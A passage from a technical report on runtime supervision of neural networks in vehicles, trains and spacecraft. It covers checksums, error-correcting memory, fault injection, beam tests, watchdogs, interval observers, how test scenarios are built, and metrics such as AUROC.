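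A similar check on the rows can locate the error. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 41 and 93, which are the row sums the product should have. The first row of the damaged product adds up to 49 instead of 41, so the error must be in the first row and second column. Subtracting the difference of 8 from that entry restores the correct value of 22.

For two n × n matrices, one such check needs n² additional multiplications, compared with n³ for the product itself. That adds 50% in the example, but only 0.4% if n is 256. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the program has to tolerate small differences and misses equally small errors. The check also covers only matrix multiplication, which took about 67% of the processing time in a measurement cited by Tedeschi and colleagues, so a third of the time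 is unprotected.

A weight that is already wrong before the multiplication is harder to catch. If the 8 in B becomes 0, the second column of the product adds up to 24. A column check calculated from the damaged B also gives 24, so it misses the error. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, warn that checksums on operations do not necessarily protect the stored weights. Engineers can catch this error by saving the row sums 11 and 15 when they load the weights. The first row of the product would then add up to 25 instead of the 41 expected from the saved sums. But Ma and Bloom point out that radiation can damage a stored checksum too, and the supervisor would then raise an alarm even though the weights are intact.

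### Repeated execution and error-correcting memory

A single processor can also provide the redundancy described earlier by running the same calculation twice and comparing the results. This takes twice the time and does not detect a damaged weight in memory, because both runs use the same weight.

Safe-NEureka, a chip design for satellites, can duplicate calculations only for critical tasks. Two halves of the chip perform the same calculation, slightly offset in time so that one disturbance is less likely to affect both in the same way. If the results differ, the chip goes back and recalculates. Tedeschi and colleagues simulated the circuit and injected 100,000 faults for each of two types of network layer. Without duplication, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults produced a wrong result, compared with 0.20% to 0.25% with it. Most of the remaining errors came from faults in the protective circuits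 themselves.

Repetition reduced the chip's throughput by 48% and the number of calculations per unit of energy by 53%. With repetition switched off, these losses were 5% and 11%. The extra circuits made the chip 15% larger.

Error-correcting memory protects stored weights by adding check bits. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, increasing memory by 12.5%. It corrects one flipped bit per group and detects two, but with three or more it may miss the error or change the wrong bits. One particle can flip several neighbouring bits, and this becomes more common as transistors shrink. Small satellites often use commercial parts without any error correction.

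Ma and Bloom simulated networks in which a third of particle strikes flipped more than one bit. They measured how long a network could run before it needed a fresh copy of its weights. Error correction multiplied this time by 1.62 if the network's error was allowed to rise by 5%, but by only 1.07 if it was allowed to rise by 50%, because by then many groups of bits contained several flipped bits.

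They also tested a repair method that needs no check bits. Training forces each row of weights to follow a smooth pattern, so a damaged weight stands out and the program can estimate its original value from the others. The method increased the running time by factors of 2.04 and 1.96. Engineers must retrain a finished network to use it.

Memory can correct a flipped bit each time the processor reads it but leave the wrong value stored. In the proton test by Memon and colleagues, the system reported an error at the same address in nine separate blocks of work. The memory corrected every read but did not rewrite the stored value. A second flip in the same group of bits would have made the error uncorrectable. Many systems therefore "scrub" their memory by regularly reading, correcting and rewriting all of it.

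### A second network that watches for bit flips

Cano-Páez and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to recognise the effects of bit flips in a classifier's output scores. In one example, a flipped bit caused a classifier to misclassify a handwritten 5 as a 7, but the scores for the other digits still resembled those of a 5, which revealed the error. They created training data by flipping bits in the classifier's weights and recording whether the class changed.

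In tests with five classifiers, the small network detected between 91% and 95% of the misclassifications. It increased the number of weights by about 1% or less and required no changes to the original classifiers. The false-alarm rate was between 2.6% and 12%, which at 10 frames per second would mean one false alarm every 0.8 to 4 seconds. Half of the test cases were misclassifications, but in orbit days may pass between bit flips, so almost every alarm there would be false. A system can easily reload the weights and repeat the calculation after a single alarm, but doing so every few seconds is hardly practical.

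The test used only images that the undamaged classifier had recognised correctly, so the results do not show how the small network would respond to the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

### Injecting faults and using particle beams

To inject a fault in software, a program picks a random weight and flips one of its bits. It then runs the network on test images, compares the results with those of the undamaged network, and restores the weight. Researchers can do this many thousands of times and know which bit caused each error.

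However, simulating faults in software can reach only part of the computer. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that such simulations cannot reproduce a flip in the counter that tells the processor which instruction comes next. Faults in the arithmetic circuits also change numbers in more complicated ways than flipping a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports more than three million hours of simulation of faults in a graphics processor's individual logic gates, in which only a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors involved a single bit. A detector that catches 99% of single flips in weights may therefore do much worse against faults elsewhere in the chip.

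In a beam test, researchers expose a working computer to protons or neutrons from an accelerator. The particles can hit any part of the computer in the beam, including control circuits and memory, and researchers usually can't tell which component failed. Because they also don't know how many bits flipped, they divide the number of failures by the number of particles per square centimetre. They use the result, called a cross-section, to estimate the failure rate for a given orbit.

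Memon and colleagues tested a small commercial computer suitable for satellites by having it classify ten everyday images repeatedly, in blocks of 100. The program stopped seven times, and the operators had to restart it, reboot the computer or switch the power off and on. Twice, the network gave wrong answers while everything else seemed normal. In the longer case, it classified 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of the ten images showed a bird.

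Those 39 answers arrived at the usual interval of 23 to 24 milliseconds. The program was still running, the operating system had logged no related error, and the memory test and power readings were normal. The researchers detected the problem only by comparing the answers with the correct ones, a check they had added for the experiment.

The three campaigns differ in what counts as a trial, so their error rates are not directly comparable:

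| Campaign | Trials | Wrong results | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips in ResNet-50's weights (Geissler and colleagues) | 100,000 | 1.8% of runs | 99.7%, by activation limits |
| Simulated faults in a satellite chip (Tedeschi and colleagues) | 100,000 per layer type | 6.5–7.6% without protection | About 96% prevented by repetition and other protection |
| Proton beam (Memon and colleagues) | 6,200 recorded classifications | 42, in two events | Neither event, by the usual system monitors |

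Another beam test suggests that silent errors can be far more common than crashes. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a proton test of a TPU, a Google AI processor. Silent corruption occurred about once per 14 to 20 rad of radiation dose, and a crash once per 5,000 rad. Memon and colleagues saw more stoppages than silent errors in their test, but they counted a silent error only if it changed the class, and they had lost the classification records for a quarter of the completed blocks.

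One remedy is to test the network periodically with a stored image whose correct answer is known. If every tenth image is a test, a network stuck on one answer will fail within ten images, but the tests use a tenth of its computing capacity. The supervisor should use several test images with different answers, because a network stuck on "bird" would pass a test with a picture of a bird. Memon and colleagues recommend such tests but did not try them.

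### Frozen, late, missing and noisy images

A camera can attach the time of capture and a sequence number to every image. The supervisor subtracts the capture time from the current time to get the image's age, and raises an alarm if the age exceeds a limit, for example 150 milliseconds. This requires the camera's and supervisor's clocks to be synchronised. If the camera's clock is 100 milliseconds ahead, an image that is 200 milliseconds old will seem only 100 milliseconds old.

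Sequence numbers reveal missing and repeated images. If image 44 follows image 42, image 43 is missing, and if image 42 arrives twice, the system has delivered an old image again. The camera should assign the number when it captures the image, because a program that assigns it later may give new numbers and timestamps to copies of the same frozen image.

The supervisor can also detect a frozen camera by comparing consecutive images. Random sensor noise changes at least some pixels from one image to the next, even if nothing moves, so a pair of identical images strongly suggests that the camera has frozen. However, heavy compression can remove this noise. A simulator may not produce any noise, so the check could raise a false alarm whenever the simulated car stops.

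Image statistics help detect noisy or damaged sensors. A pixel that keeps the same value while its neighbours change is probably defective. Large random differences between neighbouring pixels indicate noise, while an unusual lack of fine detail indicates blur or a dirty lens. These signs are ambiguous because fine detail also depends on the scene. For example, a gravel track has more of it than a smooth platform.

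A second sensor provides more independent evidence. If the wheel sensors measure 20 metres per second but the images show no movement, the camera may be frozen or the wheels may be spinning on ice. The supervisor can also compare distance measurements from a camera and a radar. If their errors are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 metre and 0.2 metres, the difference between the measurements has a standard deviation of about 1.02 metres. A threshold at three standard deviations would then cause a false alarm in 0.27% of comparisons, or every 37 seconds on average at 10 comparisons per second.

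That threshold, about 3.1 metres, would usually miss a constant camera error of 1 metre. Averaging 25 comparisons reduces the standard deviation to about 0.2 metres and makes the error obvious, but takes two and a half seconds. Averaging also helps less if successive random errors are similar.

### Watchdogs and deadlines

A watchdog is a timer that raises an alarm or restarts the computer if the heartbeat described earlier does not reset it in time. The timer should have its own circuit, because a watchdog program on the same processor can hang along with the program it monitors. The heartbeat should be sent only after the network's result is finished and checked, because a separate background task could keep sending it after the network has stopped.

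A calculation that ends too early can be just as dangerous. In an unprotected version of their chip's control unit, Tedeschi and colleagues found that faults led to wrong results more often than to a standstill. For example, a damaged counter could make the chip skip part of the calculation and report that it had finished. A "windowed" watchdog, which raises an alarm if the reset signal comes too early or too late, can catch some of these cases. It would not have detected the 39 "bird" results, because they arrived on time.

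A camera that records 10 frames per second gives the network 100 milliseconds to process each image. To guarantee that the network meets this deadline, engineers need to know the longest time it can take, which is hard to determine if it shares a processor with other programs. These programs compete with the network for the same memory connection and can push its data out of the cache, a small and fast memory close to the processor. For example, if the network takes 60 milliseconds when it runs alone and 40 of those are spent waiting for memory, another program that doubles the waiting time makes it take the full 100 milliseconds. Heat can slow the network further, because many processors reduce their speed when they get too hot.

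Measurements cannot rule out a run slower than any recorded. If none of 10,000 runs exceeds 80 milliseconds, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of runs do, provided the runs are independent and conditions stay the same. At 10 frames per second, that rate would still allow about one slow run every five and a half minutes. Engineers can reserve part of the cache for the network and limit how often other programs access the memory, but these measures slow the other programs. The supervisor still has to check each deadline and treat a late result as missing.

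Error recovery also takes time. After an error, Safe-NEureka repeats only a small part of the calculation, and the number of extra steps is known in advance. Restarting the whole task in software can take much longer, depending on how much work the fault destroyed.

### Interval observers for control loops

The faults discussed so far affect individual components, but a supervisor can also check whether the vehicle as a whole behaves as physics predicts. Suppose a car is between 39.9 and 40.1 metres behind another and is closing the gap at between 1.9 and 2.1 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the gap must be between 39.69 and 39.91 metres. If a sensor with a maximum error of 1 centimetre then reports 40.5 metres, the supervisor can detect that something is wrong.

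An interval observer is a program that calculates such bounds continuously. Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, designed one for vehicles with a neural network as the controller. The state x is a list of quantities such as positions, speeds and accelerations. At each step t, the observer calculates a new upper and lower bound for every quantity:

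$$\overline{x}_{t+1}=(A-LC)\,\overline{x}_t+Ly_t+\overline{r}_t,\qquad \underline{x}_{t+1}=(A-LC)\,\underline{x}_t+Ly_t+\underline{r}_t$$

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and C describes how the sensor measurements y_t depend on the state. The matrix L determines how strongly the measurements correct the bounds. The terms with r contain the highest and lowest possible combined effects of the network's commands, sensor noise, outside disturbances and nonlinear forces such as air resistance.

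The true state follows the same equation, but with an actual value of r that lies between the two extremes. The distance from the true state to the upper bound therefore changes from one step to the next as follows:

$$\overline{x}_{t+1}-x_{t+1}=(A-LC)(\overline{x}_t-x_t)+(\overline{r}_t-r_t)$$

The last bracket is never negative, so if the matrix A − LC has no negative entries, a true state that starts below the upper bound stays below it. The same argument applies to the lower bound. Lan and colleagues choose L so that A − LC has no negative entries and the interval stays narrow.

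The observer also needs bounds for the network's commands. Xiang's earlier design, in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (2021), calculates them layer by layer with two auxiliary networks, which is fast but ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. For example, if two neurons always output the same value between 0 and 1 and the network subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the layer-by-layer method allows anything from −1 to 1. Lan and colleagues instead find the exact minimum and maximum with an optimisation program that considers all neurons together.

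The supervisor raises an alarm if the command that reaches the engine or brakes is outside the bounds for the network's output, or if a measurement is outside its predicted interval. Lan and colleagues tested both checks in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The network had 10 neurons in each hidden layer and received a few numbers, such as the gap and the car's speed. Calculating the bounds on its output took 6 milliseconds on average, while the controller worked in steps of 100 milliseconds.

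The first simulated fault added an error of up to 0.3 m/s² to the acceleration command. The command check detected it with the exact bounds but not with the looser ones. Two other faults falsified the data that the car ahead sent by radio, with errors of up to 5 m in its position or 1 m/s in its speed. The command check missed both because the network's output stayed within its bounds, but comparing the measured gap with its predicted interval detected them.

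If the assumed limits on noise and disturbances are correct, a measurement outside the interval proves a fault, which is a stronger guarantee than a statistical detector can give. But a fault smaller than the width of the interval can go undetected. Three faults in one simulation are also too few to establish a detection rate. The simulated sensors had errors of at most 0.001, or 1 millimetre for distances, which makes them far more accurate than a normal car radar. More realistic limits would widen the intervals and could hide the small command error.

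The exact calculation is practical here because the controller is tiny. Xiang notes that verifying some properties of a larger aircraft collision-avoidance network took more than 100 hours. A camera network has hundreds of thousands of inputs, so an interval observer can't calculate its bounds in real time. The observer can instead treat the camera network's distance estimate as a measurement, but engineers must then specify the largest error the network can make.

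## How operational and stress tests are constructed

Engineers test a supervisor in two ways. Operational tests use conditions that the system should handle, while stress tests use degraded or extreme conditions or deliberately introduced faults. Both are needed because a supervisor that never raises an alarm would pass any test made up only of normal driving, and a test made up only of faults would not rule out one that raises an alarm on every frame.

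Operational tests mainly reveal false alarms and the unnecessary stops they cause. Ten hours of video at 10 frames per second contain 360,000 frames, enough to count false alarms, but perhaps none that show a person on the track or a damaged lens. Stress tests contain many such anomalies, so they mainly reveal missed detections. They are a poor guide to how often a train will stop unnecessarily, because anomalies are far more common in them than in normal service.

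The European research project VALU3S separated operational tests from stress tests for a distributed control system without a neural network. Its *Evaluation Scenarios* describes a "normal operation" test of the expected safety functions and an "inject and detect" test, for which the company Alstom and the research institute AIT modelled the controller and chose faults to introduce at different points in the control loop.

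The same condition can belong to either type of test, depending on the ODD. Rain belongs in a stress test for SMIRK, which is meant only for clear weather. A train that runs all year has to handle rain, so an alarm triggered by rain would be correct for SMIRK but usually false for the train.

### From the operational design domain to a test suite

Engineers first list the conditions in the ODD and their ranges, such as a speed of up to 70 km/h. They then look for triggering conditions such as glare. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), from a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) follows the same order, then moves on to the test strategy and the evaluation of known scenarios.

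Zhu, Philipp and Howar build test scenarios by adding triggering conditions to ordinary driving scenarios, then run them on a virtual automated driving system to find its weaknesses. Building scenarios this way makes failures easier to explain. If a car stops for a pedestrian in ordinary light but not when the sun is low, and nothing else has changed, the low sun is the likely cause.

A logical scenario is written first and gives a range for each parameter. Christensen and colleagues give the example of travelling at night in rain, with a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and precipitation and cloud cover above zero. A concrete scenario then gives each parameter a starting value, such as 11 p.m. and 4 millimetres of rain per hour, so that a program can run it.

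The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly as parameters are added, and five parameters with five values each already give 3,125 combinations. A well-chosen set of 25 runs can include every pair of values from two different parameters at least once, but may miss a failure that requires three particular values together. ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers*, guidance from an automotive standards organisation, includes a sensitivity analysis to find which parameters affect the outcome. Engineers can then test more values of those parameters and fewer of the rest.

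Each scenario also needs an expected response, which engineers should write down before the run. ASAM recommends a condition that a program can monitor during the simulation, for example that the car is less than 1 metre from the vehicle ahead while travelling faster than 10 km/h. A supervisor also needs a deadline for raising its alarm. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 70 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 23.6 metres to stop. It covers the other 26.4 metres in 1.36 seconds, so braking must begin within that time. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the alarm must come within 1.16 seconds, or 11 frames at 10 frames per second.

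After each run, engineers record whether the network was right, whether and when the supervisor raised an alarm, and what the vehicle did. The overall score depends on the mix of scenarios. safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless regional trains, sets a target of at most 1% missed obstacles across a set of scenarios. A system that misses 0.1% of obstacles in easy scenarios and 9% in hard ones would meet this target if nine in ten obstacles were in easy scenarios. With half the obstacles in hard scenarios, the same system would miss about 4.6%. Engineers should therefore report results for easy and hard scenarios separately and justify the mix.

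### The SAFEXPLAIN scenario catalogue

exida Development, the SAFEXPLAIN partner that specialises in functional safety, published the project's scenarios on 22 September 2025. exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) covers the automotive, railway and aerospace case studies. Its purpose is to define how the intended function works when a specific relevant situation occurs. A catalogue of this kind gives developers and assessors a common list to check tests against.

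The following examples show what such scenarios could look like in the three domains. They are based on the project's case studies and are not entries from the catalogue.

| Domain | Ordinary situation | Triggering condition | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | A pedestrian crosses ahead | Low sun behind the pedestrian | Brake in time, or raise an alarm while braking can still prevent a collision |
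| Train | A passenger stands in a doorway | A pushchair hides most of the passenger | Keep the doors open if the detection is doubtful |
| Spacecraft | The target is in view during an approach | The bright Earth enters the background | Use another sensor or retreat if the pose is doubtful |

### A test matrix for a pedestrian detector

A test matrix lists related tests and their expected results. The matrix below starts from the 70 km/h scenario with the pedestrian 50 metres ahead. This detector's operational design domain (ODD) includes low sun, unlike SMIRK's.

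| Test | Change from the base run | Expected supervisor response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal daylight (operational) | None | No alarm |
| Low sun (operational) | Sun directly ahead, 10 degrees above the horizon | No alarm if the detector finds the pedestrian; otherwise an alarm within 11 frames |
| Rising camera noise (stress) | Stronger random noise in each repetition | No alarm at first, then an image-quality alarm before the detector misses more than 7% of pedestrians |
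| Delayed frames (stress) | Every frame arrives 300 milliseconds late | A timing alarm at the first late frame |
| Unfamiliar object (stress) | A dog replaces the pedestrian | An unfamiliar-input alarm within 11 frames |

The type of alarm matters because a supervisor can raise an alarm without detecting the problem being tested. If it responds to the delayed frames with an unfamiliar-input alarm, it has probably reacted to something else in the images, since the frames look ordinary. Engineers should also check what the vehicle does, because an alarm about the dog would be of little use if it cancelled the braking.

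Every test should have a counterpart on an empty road. Suppose glare would hide any pedestrian, but no pedestrian is present. The detector correctly reports an empty road, so a scoring program that checks only this answer would count the monitor's alarm as false. But the detector would have given the same answer if a pedestrian had been there, so engineers can give the empty run the same expected response as its counterpart with a pedestrian.

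Another control is to run the images through the fault-injection program with the disturbance set to zero. If the supervisor raises an alarm, it may be reacting to a side effect of the program, such as a second round of image compression.

Changing only one thing at a time also saves labelling work. In the railway tests that VALU3S's *Autonomous train operations* proposes, only the daylight, the weather or the partial occlusion of objects changes between runs. Engineers label the ordinary version by hand and can use those labels to check the other versions automatically, as long as the objects stay in the same places. But a completely hidden object would still be labelled as one to detect, even though no camera could see it.

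### Severity sweeps

A single stress test shows how a supervisor responds to one strength of disturbance. In a severity sweep, engineers raise the disturbance step by step and record two points: where the network starts to fail and where the supervisor starts to raise alarms. The difference is the warning margin:

$$M = s_{\text{fail}} - s_{\text{alarm}}$$

Here s is the severity, for example the standard deviation of the noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The following figures are invented. The network counts as failing when it misses more than 7% of pedestrians, and a supervisor's alarm counts as started when it is on for at least 90% of frames.

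| Noise | Pedestrians missed | Frames with an alarm, supervisor A | Frames with an alarm, supervisor B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 4% | 6% | 1% |
| 20 | 6% | 93% | 2% |
| 30 | 15% | 100% | 9% |
| 40 | 48% | 100% | 60% |
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 97% |

Both supervisors would pass a single test at a noise level of 50. But the network already fails at 30, where it misses more than twice as many pedestrians as the requirement allows. Supervisor A starts at 20, so its margin is 10, while B starts at 50, so its margin is −20. At 30, B raises no alarm on 91% of frames.

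The step size limits the precision of these margins. A's alarm rate reaches 90% between 10 and 20, and the network starts to fail between 20 and 30, so the true margin could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 20. Engineers can repeat the sweep with smaller steps between 10 and 30.

The margin needed depends on how fast the disturbance grows and how long the vehicle takes to stop. If an overheating sensor adds one noise level per second, a margin of 10 levels gives 10 seconds of warning. That is enough for a car braking from 100 km/h at 8 metres per second squared, which stops in 3.5 seconds, but not for a train braking from the same speed at 1 metre per second squared, which takes 28 seconds. However, a very large margin makes the supervisor raise alarms while the network still works well, so ordinary dusk might be enough to stop the train.

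An average margin can hide dangerous cases. A distant pedestrian may disappear from the detector's output at a noise level of 10, while one nearby stays detectable up to 40. If the supervisor measures noise across the whole image and always raises an alarm at 20, it warns before the detector loses the nearby pedestrian but after it has lost the distant one. Engineers should calculate the margin for each scene and examine the worst ones.

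For delayed frames, the failure point is the delay at which the car no longer has room to brake. The network's error rate is the wrong measure here because the network may read every late image correctly. For a disturbance that appears suddenly at full strength, such as a camera going black, the useful measure is how many frames the supervisor needs to react, and a sweep is of little use.

### Where the tests run

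The same scenario can produce different evidence depending on how much of the real vehicle takes part:

| Setting | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | False alarms on real images | What happens after an alarm; situations nobody recorded |
| Simulation | Dangerous situations and the vehicle's full reaction | Whether real images would have the same effect |
| Stubbed interfaces on the target computer | Running time and deadlines on the final processor | Delays and faults in real sensors and actuators |
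| Hardware in the loop | How real components interact with the software | The full variety of real scenes |
| Field trials | False alarms and interactions in actual service | Most rare and dangerous cases |

Recorded data are open-loop, meaning the system's decisions do not affect later inputs. If a supervisor raises an alarm that would have slowed the car, the recording still continues at the original speed. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) criticises traditional spacecraft testing for this limitation and calls for closed-loop tests, in which each action changes the next input.

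Recordings of the events a test needs can also be hard to find. *Release of the Open Data Set* (Europe's Rail, 2026) says the railway sector lacks open, standardised datasets that include both normal operation and rare, safety-critical events. *Development of Data Factory toolchain and perform ML AI model training* (Europe's Rail, 2025) suggests using synthetic data to make up for the extreme shortage of some types of example.

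In a simulation, engineers know exactly where every pedestrian is and can repeat a collision as often as they like. But simulated images differ from real ones, a problem known as the domain gap. An international competition used the spacecraft images from *SPEED+* (2021) to compare how robust pose-estimation networks are when trained on synthetic images. Rebsamen, Höfflin and Wassner (2026), in *Validation Methodologies for AI-Based Vision Systems for Autonomous Navigation in Space*, report that a real camera can introduce differences that are too slight for people to notice but still affect pose estimation. A supervisor tuned in a simulator could treat all real images as unfamiliar, or miss a defect that the simulator never produces.

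A stub is a simple program that stands in for a missing component, for example by sending prepared images in place of a camera. Engineers can use it to test the software on the final computer before the rest of the vehicle is available. IKERLAN used stubs for the inputs and outputs of its railway algorithms, according to AIoDP. A stub can change how an application behaves. For example, one that delivers an image from memory in 1 millisecond could hide a missed deadline if the real camera takes 30 milliseconds. SAFEXPLAIN assessed how stubs affected the application in each case study, in a deliverable listed on CORDIS.

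Hobbs and colleagues add that a processor test with prepared inputs can measure timing and memory use, but not the effects of decisions. They therefore connect the flight processor to a simulator, which calculates the effect of each command. Their hardware-in-the-loop test adds a real control board and reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. They note that engineers could also introduce sensor and actuator faults in this setup, but had not yet done so themselves.

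For vision systems, the camera is the real component of most interest. Rebsamen and colleagues compare pure simulation, a robot that moves a model of the satellite in front of a camera, and their own testbed, which passes generated images through a real lens and sensor. They rate the robot best on realistic camera effects but worst on cost and closed-loop testing. Their testbed falls between the robot and pure simulation on camera effects and cost. Rebsamen and colleagues were rating their own design, and they still plan to check the testbed against images from a robotic facility of the European Space Agency.

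Robots also add their own disturbances. Hobbs and colleagues describe laboratory set-ups in which 1 metre represents 1,000 metres in space, so a positioning error of 1 centimetre represents an error of 10 metres. Such errors make the stress test demanding, but a supervisor that raises many alarms may be reacting to disturbances that come from the laboratory set-up.

Field trials include the real weather, vibration and wear that other settings leave out. They rarely include the events that matter most. safe.trAIn notes, for example, that regional trains seldom encounter obstacles. In spaceflight, even a harmless trial can be hard to arrange. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", in which operators distrust autonomous systems that have had too little testing, and this distrust prevents further testing. Early flight experiments have therefore concentrated on turning a spacecraft, which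 is less risky than moving it towards something. A train operator can reduce the risk by letting the supervisor record alarms without acting on them. This reveals false alarms but, like testing on recorded data, does not show what would happen if the supervisor intervened.

### How a test suite can flatter a supervisor

The people who design a supervisor often choose the anomalies to test it with, and they tend to think of the ones they designed it to catch. AIKO demonstrated its docking system with sensor noise, delayed frames and deliberate changes to the model. These are sensible choices, but success with them would be little evidence that the system can detect a disturbance nobody at AIKO had considered.

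The most direct remedy is to have someone else write some of the tests and keep them secret until the design is final. The French government's transport directorate (DGITM, 2023) also describes scenarios that come from outside the analysis of the system, and others based on accidents, near accidents and ordinary driving. Engineers have to filter these to fit the system's ODD, but they should not discard a scenario just because the supervisor cannot detect it.

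Engineers also build test scenarios from incidents in service. In a workflow from ASAM, they log an incident, find the parameters that influenced it, and add new logical scenarios if the existing ones cannot reproduce it. In adaptive stress testing, which Hobbs and colleagues mention as an emerging method for fast simulations, an algorithm changes the disturbances during a run and searches for plausible sequences that lead to failure.

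Artificial disturbances may also differ from real ones. A simple fog filter reduces contrast equally across the image, whereas real fog reduces it with distance. If the remaining contrast is e^(−0.03d) at a distance of d metres, an object 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 22%, so the road just ahead of a car can look clear while a distant pedestrian is hard to see. A supervisor that learned to recognise the uniform filter could miss real fog. Artificial noise can also be unrealistic. A camera's processing can turn fine grain into soft blotches, so engineers should add the noise before that processing.

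A smaller set of real foggy or noisy images can show whether the artificial ones are good enough. The two sets should look alike, and the network's error rate and the supervisor's scores should change in similar ways on both. Visual similarity alone is not sufficient, given what Rebsamen and colleagues found about imperceptible differences.

Tuning the threshold on the test cases also makes a supervisor look better than it is. Suppose that engineers try 20 versions of a supervisor on the same 50 anomalies, and that every version has a true detection rate of 80%. If their results vary independently, the best version will on average appear to detect 90%. To avoid this, engineers can tune the supervisor on one set of data, fix the threshold, and then run the final test on another. The two sets should come from different days or routes, because splitting a video frame by frame puts nearly identical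 images in both.

Supposedly normal data often contain unlabelled anomalies. Suppose engineers set the threshold so that 1% of 10,000 supposedly normal images exceed it, but 50 of these images show a dirty lens and have the highest anomaly scores. Only 50 truly normal images then exceed the threshold instead of 100, so the supervisor is less sensitive than intended. If 150 images showed a dirty lens, 50 of them would fall below the threshold, and the supervisor would accept a dirty lens as normal.

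Engineers can look for these cases by inspecting the highest-scoring images labelled normal before they set the threshold. In the final test, however, checking only the images with alarms would bias the result, because reviewers would reclassify some apparent false alarms as correct detections but leave the anomalies that the supervisor missed labelled normal. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the images without alarms, and should not know which images the supervisor flagged.

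## How detection performance is measured and reported

Engineers summarize thousands of test anomaly scores and alarms with a few metrics. The choice of metrics can affect which of two supervisors looks better and how safe the result sounds.

### What AUROC leaves out

The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. A camera running at 10 frames per second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 360 false alarms an hour. Rates above 1% make up 99% of the curve's horizontal axis.

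Two hypothetical supervisors illustrate the problem. Supervisor A scores 60% of anomalies above every normal frame but cannot tell the other 40% from normal frames. Supervisor B gives all anomalies scores like those of the highest-scoring 40% of normal frames.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | 87.5% | 38% |
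| Miss rate at 5% false alarms | 38% | 87.5% |

Detector A is much better than detector B for a train where few false alarms are acceptable. The AUROC does not distinguish the two, and B has the lower false-alarm rate at 95% detection, another common measure.

The term "false positive rate at 95% true positives" is ambiguous. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found that some papers treat anomalies as the positive class, while others treat normal images as positive. Under the first convention, the term refers to the third row of the table, and under the second, to the last row. Supervisor A's result is therefore either 87.5% or 38%, depending on the convention.

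A monitor with a 95% detection rate still misses one error in twenty, and reaching that rate can mean many false alarms. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether a lidar-based detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead of a car. Examining four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The false-alarm rate was 24% at 50% detection, 64% at 90% and 76% at 95%. At 95% detection, the monitor would raise an alarm on almost four in five frames.

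Researchers often choose a new threshold for each set of anomalies, but a vehicle cannot do this. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead fixed one threshold that gave 5% false alarms on normal images. With that threshold, ODIN, a well-known detector, missed 4% of unfamiliar images in one collection, 11% in another and 51% in a third, which contained photographs of house numbers. Its AUROC on the third collection was still 89.9%.

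A detector can also have a perfect AUROC but a fragile threshold. If all normal images score 0.49 and all anomalies 0.51, the AUROC is 1, but a slight change in lighting could reverse the order. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose averaging the false-alarm and miss rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Lower values are better, and this detector gets 0.49, while one that scores normal images 0.1 and anomalies 0.9 gets 0.10. However, rescaling the scores changes the result even if every alarm stays the same.

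### Seven measures for one supervisor

In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues observed that researchers tested most supervisors on one scenario with one metric, which made comparison impossible. They proposed six test cases and seven measures. Five of the measures describe the anomaly scores, and two describe coverage, the share of images the supervisor can accept.

They tried all seven on a supervisor that uses the maximum softmax probability. The network it monitored classified 91.9% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. The anomalies were an equal number of photographs from another collection, Tiny ImageNet.

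| Measure | Result |
|---|---:|
| AUROC | 0.857 |
| Area under the curve of precision against detection rate | 0.836 |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 28.4% |
| Precision at 95% detection | 62.3% |
| Miss rate at 95% false alarms | 0.22% |
| Coverage at which the network regains its original accuracy | 22.6% |
| Coverage at which no anomaly gets through | 0% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.857, the supervisor found little more than a quarter of the anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate. It had to reject more than three quarters of all images to bring the network back to 91.9% accuracy, although only half of the images were anomalies. Some anomalies received the lowest scores of all, so no threshold could exclude them without excluding every image. These results may partly understate the supervisor's performance, because Tiny ImageNet includes kinds of animals and vehicles that also occur in CIFAR-10.

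The second supervisor was a VAE trained on simulated images of a motorway in sunshine. It reached an AUROC of 1 both for the same motorway with added fog and for city streets. Only a plot of the scores showed that the city images scored much closer to the normal images than the foggy ones did. The test did not include a driving network, so it could not show whether the fog or the city streets would have caused errors.

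### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Half of the images in the softmax test were anomalies. On a railway, as Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi (2026), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, point out, safety-critical faults are rare. The effect on precision is drastic. Take a supervisor with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and let one frame in 10,000 be anomalous. A million frames then give these results:

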